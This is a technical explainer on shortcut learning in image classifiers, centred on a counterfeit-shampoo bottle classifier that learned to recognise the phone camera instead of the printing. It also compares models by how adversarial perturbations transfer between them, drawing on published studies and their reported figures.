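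In their most useful test for comparing models, they knew in advance which pattern the search should find. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 images, some of which carried a small added mark and the label "airplane", so the network learned to output that label whenever the mark appeared. With patterns limited to 1 per cent of the image, the search recovered the mark, and the recovered pattern was highly effective on this network. A pattern of the same size found on a normally trained network had almost no effect on that network. In a comparison across all ten classes, patterns from the normal network also worked on the networks trained with marked images, but patterns from those networks failed on the normal one.

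## A worked case: a bottle classifier that recognised the camera

Jackson and colleagues also deliberately put a shortcut into their training data. The shortcut was the camera rather than an added mark, so they did not know in advance how it would affect the pixels.

The study came out of a project with the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to detect counterfeit shampoo. The underside of each bottle carries a batch code, two lines of letters and digits printed in dots. The two manufacturers in the study use different industrial printers, which leave very small differences in the dots regardless of the characters printed. Jackson (2020) gives a slightly longer account of the study in a doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Advances for Practical Problems in Computer Vision*, and puts the accuracy of human experts at about 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The team already knew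 that if each class was photographed with different cameras, a classifier could recognise the camera instead of learning the differences in printing. They therefore collected photographs that let them include or remove the correlation between camera and class.

### Three training sets

The dataset has 3,090 colour photographs of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, cropped closely around the batch code. Four people (according to the paper) or five (according to the thesis) took them in one room under controlled lighting, using five phones: an iPhone, a Samsung, a Huawei, a Redmi and a Vivo. Each person photographed equal numbers of bottles from each manufacturer with each phone, so that a classifier could not identify the manufacturer from, for example, how a person held the bottle. The test set is a random tenth of the photographs, about 309. The phone doesn't predict the manufacturer in this set.

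Jackson and colleagues made three training sets from the rest by leaving out certain combinations of phone and manufacturer. The image counts below assume all ten combinations are equally common.

| Training set | Phones for manufacturer 1 | Phones for manufacturer 2 | Training images | ResNet34 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | all five | all five | about 2,780 | 0.974 |
| Partial | iPhone, Samsung | iPhone, Samsung | about 1,110 | 0.957 |
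| Disjoint | iPhone, Samsung | Huawei, Redmi | about 1,110 | 0.505 |

They trained five common architectures on each set, starting from ImageNet weights and adjusting every layer, and averaged the accuracy over four random seeds. The other four networks scored 0.929 to 0.979 after training on Balanced, 0.893 to 0.945 on Partial, and 0.505 to 0.573 on Disjoint. The paper's text gives the fall from Balanced to Disjoint as around 30 per cent, but its table shows 47 points for ResNet34 and 36 for AlexNet, the least affected network.

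An accuracy of 0.505 could mean that the network labels by phone or that it has learned nothing. Either kind of network would get about half of each phone's test images right, because half of them show bottles from each manufacturer. The results for each phone show that the Disjoint ResNet34 labelled by phone. It gave every iPhone and Samsung photograph the label "manufacturer 1" and nearly every Huawei and Redmi photograph the label "manufacturer 2". On photographs from the Vivo, which was not in its training set, it gave a mixture of both labels and was 54 per cent accurate.

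The results on Partial rule out a shortage of images or phones as the cause of the failure. Partial has about as many images as Disjoint and even fewer phones, yet ResNet34 learned to distinguish the manufacturers from it and did almost as well on the three phones it had never seen. The pairing of phones with manufacturers must therefore have caused the failure.

Jackson and colleagues also trained the networks to identify the phone that took each image. ResNet34 reached an accuracy of 0.999 and took fewer training steps to learn this than to learn the manufacturers. A network is therefore likely to learn the phones first when either rule would fit the training images, as in Disjoint.

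### What the perturbations showed

The team then attacked the Balanced and the Disjoint ResNet34 on the same photographs, changing the label from manufacturer 2 to manufacturer 1. The Balanced model's perturbations fell mostly on the printed code and on physical details like the seam in the plastic. The Disjoint model's perturbations formed pink and green bands in flat, empty areas and a rainbow-like band along the top of the image. Jackson and colleagues report that these bands appeared for every photograph they attacked.

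The Disjoint model must have labelled the starting photographs "manufacturer 2". It gave no iPhone or Samsung photograph that label, so they presumably came from the Huawei, the Redmi or the Vivo. If so, the attack changed the label by making a photograph resemble the iPhone and Samsung photographs in whatever way the model distinguished them from the others.

Blank plastic contains no information about the printer, so the bands suggest that the Disjoint model was responding to something other than the code. They also bear on what that something could be. Phones differ in at least five ways that might show in a photograph:

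- **Colour balance.** Each phone corrects colours in its own way.
- **Lens distortion.** A lens bends straight lines slightly, most of all near the edges of the picture.
- **Chromatic aberration.** A lens bends different colours by different amounts, which leaves coloured fringes around objects.
- **Pixel non-uniformity.** Some pixels on a sensor are slightly more sensitive to light than others, in a fixed pattern unique to that sensor.
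- **Image processing.** The phone's software filters, sharpens and compresses every picture.

Jackson and colleagues took the bands as evidence against chromatic aberration, because its fringes should appear at edges and not in flat areas. Colour balance, sensor noise or processing would better explain a cue present in flat areas all over the image.

The figure is weak evidence by itself. It shows two photographs and one architecture. Neither the paper nor the thesis gives the step size, the number of steps, a budget, the amplification factor, or how many images support the statement that the bands always appear. The attacks stopped when the label changed, so the perturbations may also differ in size. Any of the measures described earlier, such as the share of the squared change that falls on blank plastic, would have quantified the visible contrast. Training a second model on each training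 set with a different seed would have shown how much the contrast varies between training runs.

The choice of models is also a weakness. Balanced has two and a half times as many images as Disjoint and includes a fifth phone, and either difference could affect where a perturbation falls. Partial would have been a better match because it is about the same size as Disjoint, although it has only two of Disjoint's four phones. The ideal comparison would contain both manufacturers photographed with all four phones, with half as many images of each combination as Disjoint has. It would then match Disjoint in the number of images from each phone and of each manufacturer, and only the pairing of phones with manufacturers would differ.

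Still, some simple explanations for the bands fail. For instance, the way a convolutional network treats the borders of an image doesn't explain the band along the top. The Balanced model has the same architecture, and Jackson and colleagues describe no such band in its perturbations.

The researchers had created the camera shortcut, and the results for each phone had already confirmed it, so the picture did not reveal it. Someone without those results could have seen from the picture that the Disjoint model was ignoring the batch code, but the pink and green bands would have given them little reason to think of phones. The perturbations added information about where the cue lies, and the next experiments tested what it consists of.

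### Testing the possible cues

For these experiments, Jackson and colleagues altered the photographs to remove one kind of cue, then trained new networks on them and checked whether the networks could still name the phone. Guessing among five phones gives an accuracy of 0.2.

| Network | Unaltered | Binary masks | Randomised colour | 32 by 32 crops | Trained on left halves, tested on right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
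| ResNet34 | 0.999 | 0.229 | 0.992 | 0.665 | 0.992 |
| ResNet101 | 0.913 | 0.186 | 0.995 | 0.681 | 0.889 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.998 | 0.270 | 0.998 | 0.948 | 0.999 |
| AlexNet | 0.945 | 0.214 | 0.768 | 0.770 | 0.818 |
| VGG16 | 0.974 | 0.384 | 0.883 | 0.872 | 0.851 |

Small differences in the table mean little. ResNet101, for example, did 8 points better with randomised colour than without it, which probably reflects variation between training runs.

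The researchers turned each photograph into a black and white mask by thresholding it against the local average brightness. This kept the dots of the code but removed colour and texture. Lens distortion would shift the dots, so a network could still detect it in the masks. Most networks identified the phone little better than chance, and the researchers concluded that this largely rules out lens distortion.

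That conclusion is too strong, because networks trained on the masks also did poorly at the intended task of recognising the manufacturer, scoring between 0.489 and 0.616 where guessing gives 0.5. If they could not learn from the masks a difference that the printers had left in the dots, they could also have missed traces of the phone. VGG16 did learn something about the phones. It scored 0.384, which is 18 points above chance, and the random error with about 309 test images is only 2 or 3 points. VGG16 receives images shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, so it probably found fairly coarse cues, such as lens distortion or the size or spacing of the dots.

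The only follow-up test on the Disjoint set also used the masks. Networks trained on Disjoint masks showed no significant link between phone and accuracy, but a network that has learned almost nothing would show no camera bias either.

**Randomised colour.** During training, the program randomly changed each image's hue, saturation, contrast and brightness so that a phone's overall colour balance no longer identified it. The three networks that take full-size images still identified the phone almost perfectly, so colour balance is not necessary for recognising it. Results on greyscale images were about the same, which also counts against chromatic aberration, because its coloured fringes lose their colour in greyscale. Accuracy in recognising manufacturers stayed high, between 0.923 and 0.975, so this change, unlike the masks, left the intended task intact.

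AlexNet and VGG16, which work on shrunken images, lost 18 and 9 points respectively. Jackson and colleagues suggest that colour matters more when fine detail is reduced.

Each network then received only a random crop of 32 by 32 pixels, about a thousandth of the photograph. Accuracy fell but remained far above chance, and InceptionV3 still reached 0.948. A crop this small can't show how a line bends across the whole image, so this result is better evidence than the masks that networks don't need lens distortion. A map of the correctly classified crops, averaged over the dataset, showed no preferred region, although individual photographs had patches where classification failed. The crops for the map came from the training images, so memorised patches could have made it look more even than it would on new photographs.

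Jackson and colleagues interpret the success on crops as a sign that the classifier used fine texture. But a small crop of blank plastic also has an average colour, which the classifier could have used instead. They report no test that isolated texture by combining small crops with greyscale or randomised colour.

The last experiment tested whether the networks relied on pixel non-uniformity, a sensor pattern that does not repeat across the image. A network that had memorised the pattern on the left half of the images should fail on the right half, but the networks scored between 0.818 and 0.999 there. AlexNet and VGG16 also recognised phones in shrunken images, where the pattern should no longer be detectable. These two results make a strong case that networks can recognise the phones without the pattern.

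By elimination, the most likely source of the cue was the image processing inside the phones. Jackson and colleagues say their results are not conclusive, because they did not fully know how the cameras work.

The elimination has two further gaps. First, it works best if there is a single cue. If a network can use colour, geometry or texture, each will appear unnecessary when removed alone, because the others remain. Second, apart from the one run on masks, the experiments trained new networks instead of examining the Disjoint model. They show what a network can use to recognise a phone, which may not be what the Disjoint model used. Its perturbations were pink and green, so it may well have relied partly on colour, even though other networks managed without it.

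Two more experiments would have helped. The first would use photographs from a second phone of the same model, which would have the same processing but a different sensor pattern. The second would run the Disjoint model itself on greyscale versions of its test photographs. Any change in its labels would show how much it depended on colour.

### Removing the cue and retraining

The most direct test of a suspected shortcut is to remove it from the training data and retrain. If the network was relying on it, accuracy should rise on test images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. One way to remove it is to change which images go into the training set, as Jackson and colleagues did with Balanced and Partial. This shows that the phone matters, but not which trace of the phone the network uses. The other way is to alter the images. For the bottles, this would mean removing one trace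 from the Disjoint photographs while keeping the batch code readable, retraining, and checking whether accuracy rises above 0.5.

Altering an image to remove a shortcut may also remove genuine evidence. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) dealt with this risk carefully in *Fake or JPEG?*, which examined detectors trained on GenImage to spot AI-generated images. GenImage is a large dataset in which the real photographs are JPEG files and the generated images are uncompressed. JPEG compression discards fine detail and leaves faint traces, so a detector could learn to recognise compression instead of generation.

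When they compressed the generated test images, the detectors labelled many more of them as real. But compression might also have erased genuine signs of generation, so they repeated the test on uncompressed real photographs of faces, which contain no such signs. A detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney labelled 80.45 per cent of these photographs as real before compression. Light compression, at a quality setting of 95, raised this to 94.84 per cent, and a setting of 60 raised it to 100 per cent. Compression, the suspected cue, therefore changed the output in the predicted direction even when there were no signs of generation to erase.

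Grommelt and colleagues then equalised the cue and retrained, keeping only real photographs with a quality setting of 96 and compressing the generated images to match. On test images compressed at 95, average accuracy rose from 53.91 to 67.17 per cent. Image size was a second shortcut, because each generator produces images of one fixed size. After they matched the sizes as well, the average accuracy of ResNet50 detectors across eight generators rose from 71.68 to 82.74 per cent. Extra data cannot explain the gain, because the training set had shrunk from about 320,000 images to 75,000. In one case, accuracy fell by about 7 points, when detectors trained on images from Stable Diffusion had to recognise those of another generator with the same image size. This also fits the explanation, because the size shortcut had been helping there.

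They argue that random compression during training would have been a weaker remedy. It makes the two groups more alike but not equal, and it compresses the real photographs twice but the generated ones only once.

An earlier camera shortcut shows how precisely one can sometimes remove a trace. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, trained a network to work out how two patches of a photograph lie relative to each other, hoping that it would learn about objects. It turned out that a network could use chromatic aberration instead. In some cameras the green channel is slightly smaller than the other two, so the separation between green and magenta reveals where on the lens a patch came from. The remedy was to remove that one direction of colour from each pixel $q$, whose three entries are its red, green and blue values:

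$$q' = q - \frac{q \cdot a}{a \cdot a}\, a, \qquad a = (-1, 2, -1)$$

The change is hardly visible. To measure its effect, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict where in a photograph a patch came from. On the 10% of images where the network did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always choosing the centre. Removing the green–magenta direction raised the error to 0.321, which eliminated more than half of the network's advantage. Some of the remaining advantage may be due to counting only the best images.

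The same formula would suit the bottle photographs, because pink and green lie roughly along this direction. If a network trained on Disjoint photographs with this direction removed became better at recognising manufacturers, colour along it would have been part of the cue. An unchanged result wouldn't rule colour out, because the network could have switched to another trace of the phone.

Both of these remedies required someone to identify the cue first. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, let an adversarial process find it. They trained a second network, the lens, to make small changes to images that make the first network's task as hard as possible. For an image $x$ and its altered version $L(x)$, the lens minimises

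$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda \lVert x - L(x) \rVert_2^2$$

The first term falls as the first network's errors grow, and the second keeps the change small. The difference between $L(x)$ and $x$ is an adversarial perturbation, which a trained network produces without a separate search for each image. The perturbation shows what the first network relies on. Because the first network trains on the altered images, it has to learn something else.

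They tested the method with shortcuts they had added to the images. A network had to predict how far a CIFAR-10 image had been rotated, and either a small arrow or a shift between the colour channels revealed the answer. To see what the network had learned about objects, they trained a simple classifier on its representation (the vector of activations in an inner layer).

| Added shortcut | Object accuracy without the lens | Object accuracy with the lens |
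|---|---|---|
| Small arrow | 17.8% | 76.8% |
| Shifted colour channels | 19.3% | 73.5% |

Without any added shortcut, accuracy was 81.8 per cent, so the lens recovered most of the drop. But the lens alters any feature that makes the task easy, including useful ones such as the eyes in photographs of dogs. Minderer and colleagues therefore combined representations learned with and without the lens. On the Disjoint bottles, a lens might blur the batch code as well as the trace of the phone, because both predict the label.

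### Camera traces in pretrained encoders

Later work has found similar traces beyond the bottle study's five phones and unusually subtle task, in networks called encoders. These are trained on large general datasets to turn images into representations that other programs use for classification or search. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 encoders without further training. Using only their representations, a linear classifier could often tell how an image had been processed. For some encoders trained to match images with captions, such as CLIP, it was more than 80 per cent accurate at identifying which of six JPEG settings an image had.

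Cameras were harder to identify. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs with camera data from Flickr. Because people use different cameras for different subjects, the researchers covered the central 95 per cent of each photograph to hide its content. Using only the remaining border, the classifier picked the right manufacturer out of nine more than 20 per cent of the time for every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30 per cent for some. Guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time. This is consistent with the bottle study, where small crops also worked, although the accuracy here is far lower.

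They also checked whether the traces affect results. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and used one photograph to search for the other. Some encoders found the right picture almost every time when all the wrong pictures came from a different type of camera from the search photograph. When the wrong pictures came from the same type of camera, success fell below 85 per cent for at least one such encoder. The shared camera type made pictures of different things seem more alike.

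Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, looked for the cause with an experiment that resembles a graded version of Balanced and Disjoint. They assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with a chosen probability and a random setting otherwise, and trained a separate ResNet50 for each probability, from 0 to 100 per cent. As the correlation between class and JPEG setting grew, the networks' representations contained more information about the setting, and their object labels depended more on it. With strong correlations, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images with the same correlation. A Disjoint model should likewise be more accurate on a test set with Disjoint's pairing of phones and manufacturers.

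The networks also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of the camera, although only the JPEG settings had been correlated with the classes. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that such a network learns to use fine traces in general. If so, the bottle classifier may rely on more than one trace.

A network can contain traces that have little effect on its output. In a ResNet50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, JPEG settings were easy to read from the representation after two of its five blocks of layers, but harder to read in the deepest blocks. In a network trained with a strong correlation, they became easier to read all the way to the end. The phone-naming networks in the bottle study showed only that the pixels contain information about the phone, which is a weaker finding than the Disjoint model's labels for each phone.

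Ordinary datasets have such correlations too. In a large collection of captioned web images, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on three subsets of 6.4 million images each, with weaker, natural and stronger links between subject and camera settings. Stronger links consistently made the networks more sensitive to the type of camera. ImageNet has weak links between classes and JPEG settings, and the representation of a ResNet50 trained on it identified the camera manufacturer 23.8 per cent of the time. The bottle networks all started from ImageNet weights, so they may already have had features that respond to phones, which could partly explain why they learned to identify the phones so fast.

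Stojnić and colleagues reduced this sensitivity by randomly changing colours, converting to greyscale and blurring during training. One of their measures is how much object accuracy drops when the images that share the test image's JPEG setting come from the wrong classes instead of the correct one. For a ResNet50, this gap fell from 2.7 to 1.4 points, and a similar gap for camera type fell from 3.5 to 1.6. Ordinary object accuracy also fell, from 78.2 to 77.3 per cent. Adding a linear layer trained to hide JPEG settings in the finished representation reduced the JPEG gap to 0.8 points on its own and to 0.3 when combined with the random changes.

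In the bottle study, random colour changes didn't stop ResNet34 from identifying the phone. The network was trained only to recognise phones, so training rewarded the use of any trace that remained. When a network is trained to recognise objects, making the trace less reliable may be enough to favour other features. A Disjoint model lacks this pressure because the phone perfectly predicts the manufacturer in its training set.

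Some corrections that use camera labels also fail when camera and manufacturer are perfectly correlated. *Exploring the Camera Bias of Person Re-identification* (2025) examines networks that match pictures of the same person from different cameras, and finds a large camera bias on cameras from new settings. It corrects this by subtracting each camera's average representation and dividing by that camera's standard deviation, which works when every camera captures a similar mix of people. In the Disjoint training set, each phone photographed only one manufacturer's bottles, so subtracting a phone's average would remove the average difference between manufacturers as well.

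## Trying one model's perturbation on another

The pink and green bands changed the Disjoint model's label for a bottle. Running the Balanced model on the same photograph with the same bands added would test whether it responds to them too. If the bands contain only a trace of the phone, Balanced should keep its label. This test doesn't require anyone to judge by eye whether two patterns are alike.

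An attack computes a perturbation on a source model. The perturbation transfers if the altered image also changes the output of a destination model, which the attack did not use. In targeted transfer, the destination model also outputs the target label. Security researchers usually look for the attack that transfers best, because a real attacker may not have access to the destination model's weights. Comparing models instead requires using the same attack for every pair.

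### The transfer matrix

When there are several models, each can take a turn as the source, and the results form a square table called a transfer matrix. For $N$ images $x_i$ with target labels $t_i$, the entry for source $A$ and destination $B$ is

$$T_{AB} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f_B(x_i + \delta_i^A) = t_i\big]$$

where $f_B$ returns the label that $B$ outputs, $\delta_i^A$ is the perturbation from the attack on $A$, and the bracket counts as one when the labels match and as zero otherwise. The diagonal entries show how often the attack succeeds on its own source. If a diagonal entry is low, the rest of that row is hard to interpret.

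The matrix is usually not symmetric. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives one reason in a thought experiment: two models that use separate sets of input features should not share perturbations, but a perturbation from a model that uses all the features should affect both. For a four-pixel example, suppose the weight differences between the target and the other label are $(2, 2, 2, 2)$ for model F, $(4, 4, 0, 0)$ for model G and $(0, 0, 4, 4)$ for model H. All three models start at a target margin of −1.2, and the budget lets each pixel change by 0.2. An attack on F brightens all four pixels, while attacks on G and H brighten only the two that the model uses. The table gives the target margin after each attack.

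| Source | Margin in F | Margin in G | Margin in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| G | −0.4 | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| H | −0.4 | −1.2 | +0.4 |

F's perturbation produces the target label in every model, while the other two do so only in the model each was made for. A larger budget would fix some of the failures in the table but not others. At a budget of 0.35, G's perturbation would raise F's margin to +0.2 and produce the target label, because F and G share two pixels. With the same perturbation, H's margin would stay at −1.2 at any budget.

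Transfer can also be one-way because one model is more sensitive than the other. The two four-pixel classifiers described earlier needed the same pattern, one at 0.15 and the other at 0.30. If each perturbation is only just large enough for its source, the 0.30 perturbation works on both models and the 0.15 perturbation works only on its source. One-way transfer therefore doesn't prove that one model uses more features than the other. It is safer to give all perturbations the same size and repeat the test at several sizes, since the result of Dhawan's comparison of fly models and CNNs reversed when the size changed.

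### Why the target label matters

An untargeted perturbation counts as transferring if the destination model makes any mistake. ImageNet has 999 wrong labels for each image, and a perturbation may cause the model to output one of them just by degrading the image. Targeted transfer is less likely to happen by accident. If a network's mistakes were spread evenly over the labels, it would output the target about once in a thousand times, so even a 2 per cent rate would suggest that the two models have something in common. This advantage disappears when there are only two labels, as with the bottles, because any mistake then produces the target.

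Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured both kinds of transfer on ImageNet. They used five networks and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, and chose each target by hand to be far in meaning from the correct label. The perturbations had no size limit, and the typical change was about 23 grey levels per pixel value, far above the limits of 4 to 16 levels common today. The first number in each cell is the percentage of untargeted perturbations that misled the destination network. The second is the percentage of targeted perturbations for which it output the target.

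| Source | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 100 / 100 | 87 / 2 | 82 / 1 | 81 / 1 | 89 / 1 |
| ResNet-101 | 81 / 3 | 100 / 100 | 79 / 3 | 79 / 2 | 88 / 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 77 / 4 | 80 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 79 / 1 | 82 / 1 |
| VGG-16 | 78 / 2 | 83 / 1 | 83 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 95 / 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 61 / 1 | 62 / 1 | 66 / 0 | 81 / 1 | 100 / 100 |

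Off the diagonal, the untargeted perturbations succeeded in 80 per cent of trials and the targeted ones in 31 of 2,000, or 1.6 per cent. Chance would give about two targeted successes, and random noise never produced the target label, so the networks shared something. The individual targeted entries are too small to compare, because the difference between one success and four in 100 trials can easily be luck.

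Untargeted perturbations from the other networks misled GoogLeNet 88 per cent of the time on average, but GoogLeNet's perturbations misled the others only 68 per cent of the time. Perturbations did not obviously transfer better between ResNets, despite their shared design, since those from VGG-16 misled ResNet-50 at least as often as those from the two deeper ResNets did.

Liu, Chen and colleagues also compared the networks' input gradients, and found that the cosine between any two networks' gradients was close to zero. This seems inconsistent with a transfer rate of 80 per cent. To investigate, they plotted the labels that each network gave on a plane through one photograph of an anemone fish. One axis followed VGG-16's gradient and the other a random direction. The regions in which the five networks gave the correct label had similar outlines, and all were narrower along VGG-16's gradient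 than along the random direction. The first wrong label along that gradient was "orange" for all three ResNets. Farther out, the labels differed even among the ResNets.

Gradients that are nearly at right angles can still allow transfer if the perturbation is large. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 23 grey levels gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 35, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. If the destination network were linear and changed its label after a move of 0.5 along its most sensitive direction, this perturbation would need a cosine of only 0.014 with that direction to change the label. That is close to zero, but more than five times the typical cosine between random directions. Networks aren't linear over such a distance, so the calculation only shows how little overlap might be enough.

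Networks can share patterns for a target label even when targeted perturbations rarely transfer between them. Liu, Chen and colleagues perturbed images to raise the target's probability in the averaged output of four networks, then tested the images on a fifth. The fifth network output the target for 38 to 46 per cent of the images when it was a ResNet, 24 per cent when it was VGG-16 and 11 per cent when it was GoogLeNet. These perturbations were somewhat larger than the single-network ones, at about 30 grey levels, but making the single-network ones larger had not helped. The networks therefore did share patterns for the target label, and attacks on one network had mostly found other patterns that worked only on that network.

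### A slightly robust source

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) proposed using targeted transfer to compare features. They argue that when a targeted perturbation transfers, the two networks probably rely on similar information and use it in the same way. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, and assigned targets at random so that every class was the target once. The attack had an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and ran for 300 steps. At each step it randomly resized, cropped and flipped the image, smoothed the gradient and added momentum, all of which help perturbations transfer.

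The source was always a ResNet50. One copy had standard training, and the others had adversarial training with L2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. Springer and colleagues call the copies with small budgets slightly robust. A budget of 0.1, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by about a fifteenth of a grey level. The table covers four of the destination models and gives the percentage of images for which each one output the target label.

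| ResNet50 source and attack objective | VGG16 | DenseNet121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, cross-entropy | 9.6 | 40.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Standard, logit | 40.0 | 77.9 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Slightly robust (0.1), logit | 78.8 | 84.0 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| More robust (1), logit | 62.4 | 67.0 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

VGG16 and DenseNet121 are convolutional networks, like the source model. ViT is a vision transformer, which divides the image into square patches and relates them to one another. The CLIP model used here, which was trained with captions, is also a transformer. It classifies an image by finding the label text that matches it most closely.

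The first two rows use the same source network, but changing the attack's objective quadrupled the transfer rate on VGG16. A transfer rate therefore depends on both the models and the attack, so rates from studies with different attacks are not comparable. With the attack fixed, making the source slightly robust nearly doubled the rate on VGG16 and multiplied it by almost nine on ViT and by 28 on CLIP. The best adversarial training budget was about 0.1 for convolutional destinations and larger for transformers. Adversarial training beyond the best budget reduced transfer, perhaps because the source then ignored fragile features that the destinations still used.

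A class label can change because of a few features or many. To find out how much of the destination's inner activity changed, Springer and colleagues ran a second attack on the representation, which here means the layer before the logits. They picked ten photographs as targets and 990 others as starting images. For each of the 9,900 pairs, the attack altered the starting image until the source's representation of it was close to that of the target photograph:

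$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 16/255} \big\lVert F^{\text{rep}}(x) - F^{\text{rep}}(y_0 + \delta)\big\rVert_2$$

Here $x$ is the target photograph, $y_0$ is the starting image and $F^{\text{rep}}$ is the source model's representation. They then gave both images to a destination model and computed the cosine similarity between its two representations, which should have been high if the destination relied on the same features as the source.

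| Destination | Standard source | Source trained at 0.1 | Source trained at 1 | Source trained at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

This test compares two representations inside the same destination network, so the two networks don't have to arrange their activations in the same way, as they would if we added a change directly to the inner activations. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that such inner changes fail to transfer unless the two models' representations line up geometrically, even when pixel perturbations transfer.

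Springer and colleagues conclude that standard networks may share few features. When a target label does transfer between two of them, they attribute it to slight overlap or a few very vulnerable features. A slightly robust network's features, however, overlap with those of every standard network they tested.

The evidence does not fully support the first conclusion. ResNet50 was the only source, so the experiment did not test, for instance, how much VGG16 shares with ViT. Even with ResNet50 as the source, DenseNet121 is an exception, with a high rate in both tests. The cosines also lack a baseline. Two unrelated photographs can have quite similar representations in some networks, which may be why CLIP's cosine with the standard source was 0.529 even though the target label almost never transferred to CLIP. Comparisons along a row are safer, and they support the claim that slight robustness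 increases the overlap.

The ensemble result of Liu, Chen and colleagues suggests another interpretation. A standard ResNet50 may use some patterns that other networks also use and many that they don't, and an attack on it may mostly exploit the unshared ones. Adversarial training would remove some of these, so the attack would rely more on shared patterns. If so, the low rates from the standard ResNet50 reflect which patterns the attack exploited more than how much the networks have in common.

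### Comparing 69 architectures

One source cannot show how a whole group of models is related. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, measured untargeted transfer in both directions between all pairs of 69 ImageNet classifiers. Their score, Similarity by Attack Transferability (SAT), is

$$\text{SAT}(A,B) = \log\left[\max\left\{\varepsilon_s,\; \frac{100}{2|X_{AB}|}\sum_{x \in X_{AB}} \big(\mathbf{1}[A(x_B) \neq y] + \mathbf{1}[B(x_A) \neq y]\big)\right\}\right]$$

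where $X_{AB}$ is the set of images that both models classify correctly, $y$ is an image's correct label, and $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the altered images from attacks on A and B. The sum divided by $2|X_{AB}|$ is the share of perturbations that mislead the other model, averaged over both directions. The small constant $\varepsilon_s$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Two identical models score $\log 100$, or 4.61, if the attack always works on its source.

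Hwang and colleagues attacked 5,000 validation images using PGD with 50 steps and a budget of 8/255. To keep differences in accuracy from affecting the comparison, they chose classifiers that label 79 to 83 per cent of ordinary images correctly and left out those trained on extra data. They also trained several copies of ResNet-50 and the small vision transformer ViT-S in different ways. Raising $e$ to the power of their average scores gives approximate fooling rates.

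| What differs between the two models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 69% | 67% |
| Learning rate or weight decay | 57% | 68% |
| Training method, such as data augmentation or self-supervision | 26% | 31% |
| Architecture (all 69 models) | 15% | 15% |

These rates are slightly too low, because averaging logarithms gives less weight to high values, but their order is clear. Changing the seed leaves most perturbations effective, changing the training method removes more than half of the transfer, and changing the architecture removes even more. The rates for seeds also set an upper limit for other comparisons. If a perturbation from one ResNet-50 misleads another copy only 69 per cent of the time, a rate of 60 per cent between models from two different recipes would make them almost as similar as two copies from one recipe.

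To find out which design choices mattered, Hwang and colleagues described each architecture by 13 components and trained a regression model to predict the score of a pair from the components that differed. They then shuffled one component at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. The type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, mattered most, followed by the stem (the first layers that process the pixels) and the input resolution. Normalisation and activation functions had a moderate effect, and efficient kinds of convolution had little effect.

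A cluster analysis also suggests that the stem, the first layers of a network, affects how perturbations transfer. It grouped ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that first cuts the image into 4-by-4-pixel patches, with Swin-T and other transformers that start in the same way. ViT-B with 32-by-32-pixel patches and ViT-S with 16-by-16-pixel patches were in different clusters. These groupings make sense if perturbations depend on how the first layers sample the pixels. In that case, two networks may get a low score even though their later layers recognise the same objects in much the same way.

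The importance of input resolution may be partly an artefact of resizing. When two networks took images of different sizes, Hwang and colleagues resized the altered image, which can destroy the fine detail of a perturbation. The effects of the components are also hard to separate, because transformers tend to share the same type of stem, normalisation and activation function.

SAT is related to behaviour on ordinary images. When Hwang and colleagues averaged the outputs of two networks, pairs with lower scores tended to gain more accuracy, as expected if less similar networks make different mistakes. The correlation was −0.32 over 2,346 pairs, so the score accounted for about a tenth of the variation. The score has two drawbacks for comparing features: it does not record which wrong label the destination network outputs, and it averages the two directions, which hides asymmetry. A pair with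 fooling rates of 60 and 0 per cent gets the same score as a pair with 30 per cent in each direction.

### Shared data and shared tasks

If transfer reflects shared features, it should increase when two models are trained on more of the same data or on more similar tasks. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2026) supports this with two findings. Models whose training data or tasks overlapped more tended to have more similar representations, most clearly in classifiers, and vision models with more similar representations showed more transfer of adversarial perturbations. An earlier version, *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025), varied data overlap and task overlap separately but did not measure transfer.

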